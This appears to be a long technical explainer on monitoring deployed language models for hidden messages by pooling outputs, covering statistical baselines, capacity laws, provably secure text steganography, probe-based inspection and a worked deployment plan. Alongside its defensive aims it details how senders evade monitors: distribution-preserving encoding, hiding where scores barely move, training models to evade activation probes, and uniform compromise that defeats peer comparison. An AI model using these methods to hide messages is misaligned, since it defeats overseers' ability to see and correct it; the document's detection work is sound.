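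After an update to the model, the system prompt or the serving stack, the monitor needs a new baseline. It can keep the evidence it has already collected, as long as it scores each output against the baseline for the version that produced it. Each new baseline requires a fresh set of trusted outputs, 250 in the running test. Until the monitor has them, it either can't score new outputs or scores them against an outdated baseline.

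Because outputs from the same conversation are dependent, the monitor should *resample* whole conversations. It draws harmless conversations at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the outputs of each conversation together to form an artificial batch. It then computes the batch's pooled mean and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of these means shows how much a harmless source's average varies. In the example with groups of 100, this spread would be about 2.4 times the spread from resampling single outputs.

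The wider spread means a higher threshold. For a payload that shifts every score by 0.1, the number of outputs needed for a 50% chance of detection goes up from 955 to about 5,700. Resampling also needs plenty of conversations. With only 20, the estimated spread is typically wrong by about 16%, and an estimate that is 16% too low turns a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 into about 1 in 200. If one user has many similar conversations, the monitor has to resample whole users, and then it needs many users. (The simulated streams in the test of replayed responses drew each response separately, so they can't show how that test would behave on long conversations.)

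### Using other sources as the baseline

Where many sources do similar work, the monitor can look for one that differs from the rest. Ker and Tomáš Pevný developed this idea for people who share photographs on a network. They assumed that most people are innocent and used the majority to define what is normal, so the method needed no training examples or knowledge of the hiding program. Their first version, in 2011, grouped people by how similar their images were and looked for anyone outside the main group. In *Identifying a steganographer in realistic and heterogeneous data sets* (2012), they replaced the grouping with a score called the *local outlier factor*, which they found more accurate.

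Pevny (2014), in *Universal Batch Steganalysis*, the final report on their project, sets out the procedure. A program reduces each image to 274 measurements that react to hidden data more than to the picture's content. It then uses the maximum mean discrepancy, the measure that Gao and colleagues applied to language models, to compute a distance between every two people's collections. Finally, it compares each person's distance from his nearest neighbours with their distances from their own:

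local density of a person = 1 / (average distance to his *k* nearest neighbours)

outlier factor = average local density of those neighbours / his own local density

The full definition also stops very small distances from distorting the densities. A factor near 1 means that a person fits in with his neighbours. If his average distance to his neighbours is three times theirs, his factor is about 3. Because the factor is a ratio, it allows for some groups being more varied than others.

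Ker and Pevný collected over four million public images from a social network and used 200 from each of 4,000 people. In each trial they picked 100, 400 or 1,600 people at random, took 100 images from each, and hid a payload in only one person's images. They repeated every setting 500 times and averaged the guilty person's rank. With F5, an older program for hiding data in JPEG files, the method ranked the guilty person correctly once the total payload exceeded about 0.15 bits per non-zero coefficient.

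More detailed measurements at first made the results worse, because with 7,850 measurements per image, harmless variation hid the signal. At a payload of 0.1 bits per coefficient, packed into as few images as possible, the guilty person's average rank among 100 people was 40, compared with 50.5 for guessing. Ker and Pevný then looked for combinations of measurements that respond to a payload but vary little among innocent images. The average rank improved to 1.6 when they used examples made with F5 itself, and to between 1.9 and 8.8 with examples from four other hiding programs. These results are slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the number of combinations that did best on the test, but they suggest that examples from one hiding method can help to find another. With this approach, the monitor again needs some examples with payloads.

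Someone always ranks first, even in a network where nobody hides anything, so ranking first doesn't prove guilt. Every trial contained one guilty person, so the average ranks don't measure how often the method would accuse someone in an innocent group. If a monitor turned the score into a test with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 per person, the test would still accuse an average of 1.6 people in an innocent network of 1,600. Kaziakhmedov, Fridrich and Bas (2025) likewise warn in *Effect of Acquisition Noise Outliers on Steganalysis* that high false-alarm rates make it harder to find the one steganographer in a social network.

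The method can also fail outright. Wu (2018), in *Feature Bagging for Steganographer Identification*, tested it on 5,108 images from a Chinese website, giving 100 images to each of 50 simulated people. For files saved at JPEG quality 90, the guilty person's average rank was about 25, no better than guessing, at every payload from 0.1 to 0.3 bits per coefficient. At the lowest payload, the method did no better than guessing at any of the five quality settings. Differences between people can't explain this, because Wu assigned the images to them at random from one pool. He blames the distance measure, because the ordinary straight-line distance worked at quality 90. The way he prepared the measurements may also have contributed. He only put them on a common scale, whereas Ker and Pevný also removed the correlations between them, a step they found essential.

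### When the peers are not comparable

In real networks, the person being tested may differ from most innocent users. Pevny calls differences between people's cameras and images the main cause of false accusations. In one experiment, he and Ker trained a separate detector on the images of each of nine photographers, then classified each photographer's images by a vote of the other eight detectors. Error rates ranged from 0.6% to 13.7% across photographers. Subtracting each photographer's average for clean images cut the highest error rate to 7.8%, but it raised the rate for four of the nine.

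They also built a detector that could leave an image unclassified when it was unlike anything in the training data or when the evidence conflicted. On images from unfamiliar photographers, its false-alarm rate was 4.1%, compared with 16.5% for an ordinary detector, but it left about 54% of the images unclassified. That may be a worthwhile trade-off for someone who pools many outputs.

None of these studies tested language models, but peer comparison applies to them too. Servers that run the same model and receive requests at random are unusually good peers. A change in the prompts or a simultaneous update affects all of them, so the shift cancels when the owner compares each server with the others. With 20 servers, the standard error is only about 3% larger than it would be with a perfectly known baseline. But if the owner updates one server before the others, that server will stand out for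 a harmless reason.

User accounts are worse peers because people request different kinds of writing, such as contracts or poems. Suppose the standard deviation of honest accounts' long-run average scores is 0.05 times that of individual output scores. A payload that shifts every score by 0.1 of the individual-score standard deviation then moves a typical account only about two account-level standard deviations from the average, even with unlimited outputs. A monitor could compare accounts with similar prompts, but each account would then have fewer peers.

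Peer comparison also works only if the peers aren't hiding messages. If an attacker compromises every server in the same way, none of them is an outlier. A model that learned during training to hide messages behaves the same on every server, so comparing servers can't detect it.

### From an anomaly to a hidden message

A significant result means the outputs would be surprising if the source matched its baseline. It doesn't identify the cause, which may be harmless, like the rounding flaw that triggered the pooled test in *STEALTH*.

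The chance that a flagged source is hiding messages depends on how common hidden messages and harmless changes are. Suppose one source in 10,000 hides messages, and a pooled test catches it 90% of the time with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. The test will flag about ten honest sources for every guilty one, so a flagged source has about an 8% chance of being guilty. If 1% of honest sources have changed in a harmless way that the test also detects, that chance drops below 1%.

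The first follow-up should be to restore the old conditions one at a time and see whether the anomaly disappears. If a clean copy of the model shows the same shift on the same prompts and settings, the shift can be explained without a tampered server hiding messages. If the shift disappears when the owner returns to the previous system prompt, the new prompt is the likely cause. The monitor should use fresh outputs for these checks, since the outputs that raised the alarm will look unusual in any similar test.

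Running the same model, prompts and seeds on a trusted machine is an especially useful way to locate the source of a shift. If the shift remains, it comes from the model or the prompts. If it disappears, the original machine caused it, through either tampering or a difference in hardware or software. Mismatches at wide margins are unlikely to come from rounding, but a software fault could still cause them. Testing an identical machine without the suspected tampering would help to settle the question.

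None of these checks proves that a message exists. Pevny regards breaking the key and extracting the message as the step that would show guilt, and he and Ker tested a method for images. Many hiding programs turn a password into a key, which also unlocks a short record of the payload's length. The investigator tries every plausible password on several images. A wrong password usually produces lengths that are impossible or that disagree with a detector's estimates. The evidence for each key adds up across images:

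log-probability of key = log-probability before the test + sum over images of ln P(estimated length, given the length that this key yields) + a constant

In one experiment with OutGuess, another program for hiding data in JPEG files, six images made with the same key were enough on average to identify the key. The investigator had to know the hiding program and already have images that carried payloads.

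Decoding a hidden message from a language model's text would usually be hard. A monitor may not know the encoder, and nobody can try every value of a random 256-bit key, so a failed attempt doesn't clear the source. An apparent success can also mislead, because an investigator who tries a million decoders will probably find one that produces a given 20-bit pattern by chance. A long, intelligible message, or a match with a secret that the source had access to, would be much stronger evidence.

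## How much can be hidden from a pooled test?

A sender who expects the monitor to pool outputs has to hide less in each one. His total payload can still grow as he sends more outputs, and how fast it can grow depends mainly on how accurately he imitates an honest source.

### The square-root law

Suppose that a payload of *p* bits shifts an output's score by *cp* standard deviations, where *c* depends on the hiding method and the score. For bell curves, the KL divergence is half the squared shift, so the evidence in *n* outputs is

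nD = n c² p² / 2

To keep his risk constant as *n* grows, the sender must shrink *p* in proportion to 1/√n, so his total payload, *np*, grows only as √n.

In an invented example, 10 bits shift a score by 0.1 standard deviations, and the sender accepts a 10% chance of detection by a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000:

| Outputs | Safe payload per output | Safe total payload |
|---|---|---|
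| 100 | 18 bits | 1,800 bits |
| 10,000 | 1.8 bits | 18,000 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 bits | 180,000 bits |

A hundred times as many outputs carry only ten times as much payload.

The law doesn't depend on bell curves. If a sender uses the cold-or-chilly code for a fraction *f* of his choices, he writes "chilly" with probability 0.2 + 0.3f. For small *f*, the divergence is about 0.28f² nats per choice, so halving the payload cuts the evidence to a quarter. The same law usually holds if he concentrates the payload in a few outputs. If a small share *r* of outputs carries a full load, the evidence per output is roughly proportional to r². The exception is when fully loaded outputs have a feature that honest outputs never have. One such output can expose the sender, so the number he can safely send doesn't grow with the total number of outputs.

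Ker conjectured the law in 2006 and proved it in *A Capacity Result for Batch Steganography* (2007). The proof assumes a large batch of n independent images with equal capacity, and a detector that estimates each image's payload with an error that behaves regularly. As n grows, the monitor becomes almost certain to detect the payload if the total payload grows faster than √n, and no better than chance if it grows more slowly.

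### When the exponent is not one half

Real images vary in how well they hide a payload, and a sender can exploit this. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) studies senders who use their own detector to choose where to hide. The paper writes the safe payload as a constant times n^γ, so the square-root law corresponds to γ = 0.5.

Consider a sender who fills the *k* images that move the detector's score least. Suppose that the share of images with a squared shift below *x* is proportional to x^β when *x* is small. The *k* quietest of *n* images then have squared shifts of around (k/n)^(1/β), and together they give evidence of about k × (k/n)^(1/β). Keeping this constant gives

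k ∝ n^(1/(1 + β))

When β = 1, this is the square-root law. A smaller β means more images barely react to a payload, which brings the exponent closer to 1. For the four detectors in the study, β was between 0.33 and 0.47, which predicts exponents of 0.68 to 0.75.

The experiments used 75,000 greyscale photographs and batches of 16 to 4,096 images. The payload was always set so that the monitor's false-alarm and miss rates averaged 20%. Of the four detectors, SRNet, B4 and Xu2 were neural networks, and SRM was an older, weaker classifier. One sender filled the quietest images. The other spread the payload so that every image's score moved by the same amount, except for images too quiet to move that far, which he filled completely.

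| Sender's detector | Monitor's detector | γ with equal shifts | γ with the quietest images filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu2 | Xu2 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| B4 | Xu2 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| SRM | Xu2 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| SRNet | SRNet | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| B4 | SRNet | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| SRM | SRNet | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| SRM | SRM | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Xu2 | SRM | 0.80 | 0.70 |

With an exponent of 0.85, a hundred times as many images carry 50 times the payload, but with an exponent of 0.13 they carry less than twice as much. A mismatch does the most harm to a sender who fills the quietest images, because images that are quiet under a poor detector may be conspicuous under a better one.

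Dworetzky and Fridrich conclude that mismatched detectors lower the exponent whichever side has the better one, and they advise the monitor to keep its detector secret and different from the sender's. The advice is sound, but the conclusion is slightly too broad, because when the monitor had SRM and the sender equalised the shifts, the exponent was 0.77 with matched detectors and 0.78 to 0.80 with mismatched ones. Most curves for mismatched detectors bent at the largest batches, so a single exponent may not describe much longer streams. The payload searches drew scores from bell curves fitted to each image, which the researchers say gives essentially the same scaling as real embedding.

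These results are for images, and there seem to be no published exponents for text. A text sender could try the same thing by hiding more in answers where doing so barely changes the monitor's score. Those answers are easier to find if the monitor publishes its reference model and its score.

### Why a language model can escape the law

The square-root law assumes that every payload changes the distribution a little. This is hard to avoid when altering a photograph, because nobody knows the exact distribution of natural photographs, but someone running a language model can read the exact probability of every possible next token. If they replace the sampler's random numbers with an encrypted payload that is just as random, each token still appears with the same probability. D is then zero for anyone who sees only the text, and the payload can grow in direct proportion to the number of outputs.

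If a sender could use all 0.39 bits of surprisal per token that Karvonen and colleagues measured, a 500-token answer would carry about 195 bits, and 10,000 answers nearly 2 million bits. The sender in the square-root example, however, could safely hide only 18,000 bits.

Recent schemes approach that limit. In *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, Pang and Bai (2026) have the receiver keep a list of possible messages and narrow it as the text continues, which wastes less of each token's information. They prove that the payload can approach the text's entropy. Their method requires both parties to have the model's full next-token probabilities, but *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* needs only an interface that accepts a seed.

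Capacity falls sharply if the message has to survive editing. *STEAD* (2026) reports that PSARS, an earlier scheme designed to withstand edits, hid 13.8 bits per 1,000 tokens in text with an entropy of 3.48 bits per token, or about 0.4% of the available entropy. *STEAD*'s scheme, which uses a different type of language model, hid considerably more.

Zero divergence also holds only when the monitor compares outputs with the model's own distribution. If the monitor expects a person to be writing, perfect sampling from a model doesn't make an account look human. It also doesn't protect a sender on a compromised server from an owner who can replay the request with the recorded seed.

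### What the two kinds of security promise

*Information-theoretic security* limits what any monitor can learn from the text, however much computing power it has. In Cachin's definition, a scheme is perfectly secure if the relative entropy D between ordinary and message-carrying text is zero, and ε-secure if D is at most ε. Perfect security holds for any number of independent outputs, but an ε-secure scheme loses its protection as the monitor collects more of them.

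Perfect security for arbitrary messages requires the parties to share a random key as long as all the messages they will ever hide, combined. In practice, they instead share a short key and use a pseudorandom generator to stretch it into a long sequence that looks random. A monitor with unlimited computing power could try every key and check whether one produced a sensible message.

*Computational security* therefore covers only monitors with feasible amounts of computing power. In the definition that Pang and Bai use, the monitor knows everything except the key. It can repeatedly query either the encoder or the honest model, and it may choose the messages that the encoder hides. The scheme is secure if

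| P(monitor says "hiding" for the encoder) − P(monitor says "hiding" for the honest model) | ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is a security parameter, such as the key length, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of λ.

The definition allows many queries, so it already covers pooling. If a feasible monitor's advantage on one output is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, then with fresh pseudorandom numbers for each output, the monitor's advantage over a trillion outputs is at most about 2⁻⁶⁰. But the definition compares outputs of equal length, so it doesn't rule out detecting a sender by the length or timing of his messages.

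A scheme can meet one of the two definitions but not the other. Yan and colleagues list Meteor, an early practical method, among those that change the model's distribution, while Pang and Bai describe it as computationally secure. ADG, the other method on that list, sorts tokens into groups whose total probabilities are only approximately equal. This small imbalance recurs in every output, so a pooled test may detect it given enough outputs.

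### Where real encoders depart from the proofs

Real encoders can also leave traces because the receiver gets text, not tokens. The same text can often be split into tokens in several ways, and a wrong split ruins the decoding. According to *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography* (Jiang, 2026), some remedies change the output distribution. Suppose one remedy always avoids a set of tokens whose total probability is 0.001 at each position. An honest source would go 6,900 positions without producing any of those tokens only about one time in 1,000. A monitor that knew which tokens to look for could therefore flag the sender from their absence after about 14 answers of 500 tokens each.

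Jiang also shows that a sender can avoid this trade-off with a modest loss of capacity. Ambiguous text was rare, at no more than 11 in 1,000 tokens across English, Chinese and Japanese, but the receiver needs a rule that works at every step. Jiang's method left 91% to 93% of the text's entropy available for the payload and recovered every completed message.

Rounding can leave traces of the same kind. An encoder with 12-bit precision divides the range from 0 to 1 into 4,096 equal cells. A token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 should get about a twenty-fourth of a cell. If it gets no cell, it never appears, and if it gets a whole one, it appears about 24 times as often as it should. Neither error would be noticeable in a single answer.

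The pooled count of very improbable tokens in *STEALTH* can reveal such errors. The paper's detection tests compared 2,000 comments per model family from each of three kinds of source: its own hiding scheme, honest sampling by the same procedure with fresh random numbers, and ordinary honest sampling. The pooled count exposed both 12-bit and 16-bit encoding. The result for 32-bit encoding was borderline. Tokens with probabilities below 1 in 65,536 and below 1 in 17 million were too rare, but chance alone produces a shortage that large fairly often. If the shortage is real, about 2.4 times as much text would give an even chance of detection at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. The test also flagged an honest sampler, so the monitor should take its baseline from the sampler the source uses, not from exact arithmetic.

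Reusing randomness is a more serious mistake. Suppose a sender uses the same stretch of pseudorandom numbers for every answer, and every payload begins with the same 20-bit label. Each answer alone follows the model's distribution exactly, so no per-output score reveals anything. But whenever someone repeats a prompt, the answer opens with the same words. If the label occupies 20 choices between two equally likely options, two answers without hidden messages would agree on all of them about once in a million times. A monitor could therefore detect the reuse by comparing just two answers, but averaging per-output scores might never reveal it.

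Differences in hardware cause more trouble for the receiver, because a small change in the probabilities between two machines can make extraction fail (*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*). The sender can add error correction or avoid near-ties, but this reduces capacity and may alter the distribution.

All these schemes need a program that controls the sampler. Without one, a model has to hide messages through its own choice of words, and current models do this badly. When Tailor and colleagues told GPT-5.4-mini to place a message in the initials of alternate sentences, it placed every letter correctly in only 17 of 400 texts, and 337 were too short to hold the message.

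### Can a payload pass for ordinary fine-tuning?

Harmless fine-tuning changes a model's output distribution, so a model fine-tuned to leak secrets doesn't have to match the original model's distribution. Its payload only has to fit within a change of normal size. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) argues that large payloads can fit, and concludes that comparing output distributions is the wrong way to look for this attack.

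Their setting divides the vocabulary into groups, and the choice of group carries the payload. With 1,024 groups, each token carries 10 bits. Their first theorem gives the smallest KL divergence needed to make a required token the model's most likely one. The cheapest way is to raise that token and lower the ones above it until they tie. In their example, the top token has a probability of 0.5, the required one has 0.3, and the rest share 0.2. The cost is

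ln( 1 / (2√(0.5 × 0.3) + 0.2) ) ≈ 0.026 nats

They say that this is much less than fine-tuning normally causes.

The example can't apply to 1,024 groups. Probabilities sum to 1, so at most three groups can contain a token with a probability of 0.3, but the payload selects all the groups equally often. If the other 1,022 groups share the remaining 0.2 evenly, the required token usually has a probability of about 0.0002. The theorem's formula then gives about 1.23 nats per token, nearly 50 times as much. The token choice also has only about 3.5 bits of entropy, so a sender can't put 10 bits into it and keep the word frequencies natural.

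Making the required token the most likely one isn't enough to send it reliably. After the smallest possible change, a sampler at temperature 1 would pick that token about 40% of the time in the original example and 11% of the time in the corrected one. A model that always printed its most likely token would send the message reliably, but the corrected example's text would average about 12 bits of surprisal per token under the original model, which a simple perplexity filter would detect.

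The second theorem gives a lower bound on perplexity of 2^((*N* − 1)/*N*) for *N* groups, which never exceeds 2. This perplexity measures how well the altered model predicts the original model's top token, whereas a monitor scores the altered model's text with the original model. Both theorems give only lower bounds on distortion, so a sender may have to accept more than these minimums.

The argument is more plausible for one bit per token, the rate used in the experiments. With two groups and the same probabilities, the minimum KL divergence averages about 0.013 nats per token. Westphal and colleagues measured the actual KL divergence and judged the increases to be typical of heavy fine-tuning, but they used 20 prompts of 32 tokens each, which is a small sample for a claim about what a pooled test would detect.

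Even 0.013 nats per token adds up to 6.5 nats over a 500-token answer, so a pooled test could soon distinguish the altered model from the original. But it would also flag a harmlessly fine-tuned model. A monitor whose only baseline is the original model can therefore detect the change but can't attribute it to a payload. An owner who can repeat the fine-tuning with trusted data would have a better baseline.

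Loss of ability might also be a sign of a hidden channel. Models trained only to hide secrets lost between 9 and 33 percentage points on average across four standard benchmarks. Mixing in 25% ordinary training examples reduced the smallest loss to 2.7 points without removing the hidden channel.

### Looking inside the model

Westphal and colleagues propose examining the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally to produce each token. A *linear probe* is a simple statistical model used to predict something from these numbers. If a language model is about to encode a secret from its prompt, that secret should be easier to predict from its activations.

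They put 1,000 different four-letter secrets into prompts unlike those used in training, and recorded the activations while each model wrote 32 tokens. For a defender who knows the encoding, they trained 32 probes, one for each hidden bit. At the last layer, these were usually 95% to 100% accurate on the altered models and about 60% accurate on the originals. For a defender who doesn't know the encoding, they trained another probe to recover a numerical representation of the secret, and it also generally did better on the altered models. This is still a pooled measurement, since the probes are trained on many runs, but the data come from inside the model.

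In a control experiment, the researchers scrambled the bits so that nobody could recover the secret from the text. The probe for the whole secret still worked on every model except one that was fully fine-tuned. The bit probes, however, distinguished altered from original models in only three of eight cases.

An attacker can train a model to evade the probes. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters to hide 32-bit secrets from a probe that was refitted repeatedly during training. The final models conveyed the whole secret in 58% to 79% of answers and evaded both linear probes and a small neural network that was not used in training. The detection rule flagged a model only if the signal was unusual at every layer tested, so a looser rule might have caught some of them.

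The researchers restored detection on all five models with prompts that kept one fixed sentence and varied only the topic. They believe the evasive models had mixed the secret with incidental differences in wording, so removing those differences exposed it. However, they set the 5% false-alarm rate using unmodified models, so that rate doesn't show how often the probes would flag a model fine-tuned for a harmless purpose. Using probes also requires access to the activations and some idea of which secret to look for.

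### Measuring whom the message helps

Anwar and colleagues start from what a message is for. If it contains hidden information, a receiver who knows the code should be able to do something with it that others can't. They compare this receiver with a *sentinel*, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Each attempts the same task with and without the message. The *steganographic gap* is

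gap = (receiver's score with message − receiver's score without) − (sentinel's score with message − sentinel's score without)

Dividing the gap by the receiver's improvement gives the fraction of the message's benefit that the sentinel misses.

In one experiment, models tracked whether a coin showed heads or tails and learned to reason in code words. One model wrote "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Its notes raised its accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel that knew only "Sun" and "Moon" gained 37 points from them, missing 15 points, or 29% of the benefit. A sentinel that knew none of the code words missed 92% of the benefit.

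The measure needs no benign baseline for the text, and in principle it works even when D is zero. But the experiments used ciphers and code words that a reader could easily notice, so they don't test it on a perfectly secure scheme. The monitor must also be able to replay the message to both parties, test their responses safely and see the effect within the task. The measure suits a model that reads its own reasoning, because the monitor can run that model again as the receiver, but it doesn't help when the receiver is an unknown person outside the company.

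The result also depends on the task, so a monitor that chooses the wrong one will miss the message. Anwar and colleagues enciphered the words in reasoning about mathematics and other subjects but left the numbers readable. The gap was close to zero when the task was to answer the question, and large when the task was to find remarks showing that the model had detected it was being tested.

The gap also depends on the choice of sentinel. A weaker sentinel sometimes gained more from readable notes than the receiver did because it had more room to improve, which made the gap negative. The gap can also be positive when nothing is hidden, since a model may interpret its own harmless shorthand better than another model does.

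Small gaps take many trials to detect. If all four scores are accuracies near 50% from independent trials, having an even chance of detecting a gap of 5 percentage points takes about 3,800 tasks per score, at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. Giving both models the same tasks should reduce that number, but the monitor would still have to pool results from many messages.

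## What would it take to monitor a deployed model this way?

A hypothetical company runs a coding agent that writes 5,000 outputs a day on ten servers, about 100 for each of 50 customer accounts. The security team wants to know whether any of this text carries hidden messages. As in the earlier bell-curve example, a payload shifts an output's score by 0.1 standard deviations. All figures for this deployment are illustrative arithmetic and, except where noted, assume independent outputs and a correct baseline.

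### What counts as one source?

The team first has to decide which outputs to pool. If it suspects that the model learned during training to hide messages, it should pool everything the model's weights produce. If it suspects a tampered server, it should pool by server, and if it suspects that a customer is steering the agent, it should pool by account. A company that uses the same weights for several agents would also want to test each agent separately, since a system prompt or tool may affect only one of them.

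The wrong choice can be very costly. This table gives the time each test needs for a 90% chance of detection at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, if requests go to servers at random:

| Where the hiding happens | Pool all outputs | Pool by server | Pool by account |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every output | 9 hours | 4 days | 19 days |
| On one server | 38 days | 4 days | 5 years |
| In one account | 2.6 years | 26 years | 19 days |

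When a guilty source is split into parts, each part has to supply the full 1,910 outputs by itself. Merging a guilty source with innocent ones also makes it harder to detect. One guilty account among 50 moves the overall average by only 0.002 standard deviations, so the merged test needs 2,500 times as many outputs.

The team doesn't know who might be hiding messages, so it should run all 61 tests: one for the agent, ten for the servers and 50 for the accounts. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 1 in 1,000, it can allow each test a false-alarm rate of 1 in 61,000. Each test then needs about 2,950 outputs instead of 1,910, which is a small drawback compared with pooling at the wrong level. A customer can also appear as many sources by opening new accounts, which is one reason Rinberg and colleagues recommend identity checks.

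### Which outputs should the team include, and what should it log?

The team should include in the pool everything a receiver could read. For a coding agent, that means code, comments, commit messages and calls to outside tools as well as chat replies. If the team tested only the replies, a sender could hide data in the commit messages. Each type of output needs its own baseline, and the team has to fix the rule for including outputs before it sees any scores. If staff added outputs that customers had reported as odd, for example, the average score could move away from the baseline even for an agent that hides nothing.

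Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that the natural unit of study for a deployed model is the whole interaction, including the feedback that shapes the next prompt. The log should therefore record each output with its task and full context, including what the tools returned. Besides the seed and software versions needed for replay, it should include the account, server, time, sampler settings and system prompt, which the team needs to choose the right baseline and regroup the outputs later.

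The log should include discarded attempts too. Suppose a compromised server generates honest answers to each request until one happens to encode the next three bits of a payload, then sends that one. This takes eight attempts on average. The chosen answer would pass a replay with its own recorded seed, but the discarded attempts would reveal the scheme. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a limit on retries that auditors can check.

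An attacker might also alter the log afterwards. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing a cryptographic hash of every record, a short value computed from the record that changes if anyone edits it. Other systems would keep copies of the hashes they had seen, so an attacker would have to compromise many systems at once to rewrite the log.

### How many outputs should the team check?

If the team checks 1% of outputs at random, the agent will write about 100 times as many before the test has enough evidence, or 191,000 instead of 1,910. The penalty is smaller when outputs from the same task resemble one another, because a small random sample rarely includes two of them. The last column below assumes that the agent works on 50 tasks a day, with 100 outputs each and a correlation of 0.05 within a task:

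| Share checked | Outputs checked per day | Time to 90% detection, independent outputs | Time to 90% detection, correlated outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 9 hours | 2.3 days |
| 10% | 500 | 3.8 days | 5.7 days |
| 1% | 50 | 38 days | 40 days |

When outputs are correlated, checking 10% of the traffic gives about 40% of the evidence, which may be a good tradeoff. Checking 1% gives about 6%.

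A very large service can check a far smaller share of its outputs and still collect many. Rinberg and colleagues consider a service that sends about 500 million messages a day. If 1% of them carried a payload, a random sample of about 0.02% would have a 99% chance of including at least 1,000 of those. But at that rate, the team would sample an output from an account that receives 100 a day about once every 46 days. The team can therefore use such a small sample to test the weights, but not individual accounts.

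### How long should the team keep the evidence?

The longer the team accumulates evidence, the fainter the payload it can detect. If it checks every output and keeps 30 days of scores, it has a 90% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.011 standard deviations. If it checks only 1% of outputs, the shift must be 0.113 for the same chance, so the team would probably detect the example's shift of 0.1, but not reliably. Outputs from before a source started hiding messages can mask the change, so the team could run a test that restarts regularly alongside the long window, which would look for faint, steady payloads.

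The monitoring team could delete each output's text after scoring it, because calculating a pooled mean requires only the number of outputs and the sum of their scores. But then the team couldn't rescore the outputs if the baseline turned out to be wrong, and it would have little to examine after an alarm. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the text for a few weeks and the scores, with their task types and software versions, for much longer.

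### How many false alarms can the team afford?

At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 per source, a company that tests 10,000 harmless sources should expect about ten alarms. If it tests a fresh batch from each source every month, it should expect about 120 a year. A running e-process with an alarm threshold of 1,000 would produce at most ten on average over the sources' lifetimes. The 1% lifetime limit that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose would permit up to 100.

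The company can choose a false-alarm rate based on how many alarms it has time to investigate. If its staff can handle one false alarm a month from 10,000 sources, each monthly test needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. For the same 90% chance of detection, that takes about 2,500 outputs per source instead of 1,910. These calculations cover only false alarms that occur by chance. When sources share a baseline, an error in it may set off many alarms at once.

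### What does an alarm mean?

Bayes' rule combines the test's error rates with the *prior*, the share of sources that the team believed were hiding messages before it ran the test:

P(hiding, given an alarm) = πd / ( πd + (1 − π)α )

Here π is the prior probability that a source hides messages, d is the chance of detection and α is the false-alarm rate. Suppose one source in 1,000 hides messages. Of 10,000 sources, ten then hide messages, and a test with 90% detection catches nine of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the test also flags about ten sources that hide nothing. A flagged source therefore has a 47% chance of hiding messages.

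| Prior | Chance of hiding after an alarm, false-alarm rate 1 in 1,000 | Chance of hiding after an alarm, false-alarm rate 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 47% |

Dimgba and Williams cite a 2000 paper by Axelsson that made the same point about alarms for computer intrusions. The prior is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody seems to have measured how often deployed models or their users hide messages. The table also leaves out harmless changes in a source, and accounting for them would lower these figures.

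A running likelihood ratio lets the team match its response to the strength of the evidence. The odds that a source is hiding messages are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio, if the team has modeled both kinds of source correctly. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, a ratio of 1,000 gives about even odds, and a ratio of 100,000 gives about 100 to 1. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 takes about 920 more outputs on average, or four and a half hours for the whole agent. The team could start with low-effort checks at 1,000 and save disruptive measures for 100,000.

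### What should happen after an alarm?

A pooled alarm doesn't identify which outputs carry the message. Suppose that a tenth of the agent's outputs carry a payload that shifts their scores by a full standard deviation, so that the average shift is again 0.1. On a typical day, about 17 of the 5,000 outputs score above 3, of which 11 carry a payload and six don't. The other 489 outputs with a payload score lower. Someone who read only the 17 highest-scoring outputs would therefore miss nearly all the payloads, even if they could recognise them.

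The team should first recheck the calibration. It can look for recent changes to the prompts or software, check whether other sources triggered alarms at the same time, and rescore some stored baseline outputs. If the average score of those outputs has changed, the scoring software has changed, and the agent may be behaving normally.

If the calibration holds up, the team can collect another 1,910 outputs in nine hours and test those. An alarm caused by chance has a 1 in 1,000 probability of recurring, so a second alarm would raise the 47% in the example to 99.9%. That figure assumes that chance is the only innocent explanation. A biased baseline would probably set off both alarms.

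The team can then try to narrow the anomaly by time, server, account or type of task. This works well if the payload is concentrated. If the whole shift comes from one of 20 equally common task types, scores for that type must rise by two standard deviations, and ten outputs of that type would be enough to show it. An evenly spread shift is much harder to see in small groups. An hour of traffic contains about 208 outputs, and their average would typically move by only 1.4 standard errors. If the shift is about the same in every group, the most likely causes are those that affect all outputs, such as the weights, the system prompt or the baseline.

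Inspecting the model takes the most effort, so it should usually come last. Depending on the suspected cause, the team might replay outputs on a clean machine or examine the model's activations.

In the meantime, the team may want to limit the damage. Rinberg and colleagues suggest temporarily reducing the amount of output, isolating suspicious machines to examine them, and contacting the users involved. They want users to be able to explain themselves and appeal, because unusual but legitimate work, such as creative writing, may trigger an alarm. Xie also suggests switching to another system or suspending a single feature. If there is a 47% chance that a source is sending hidden messages, taking one of ten servers offline seems reasonable, but closing a customer's account doesn't.

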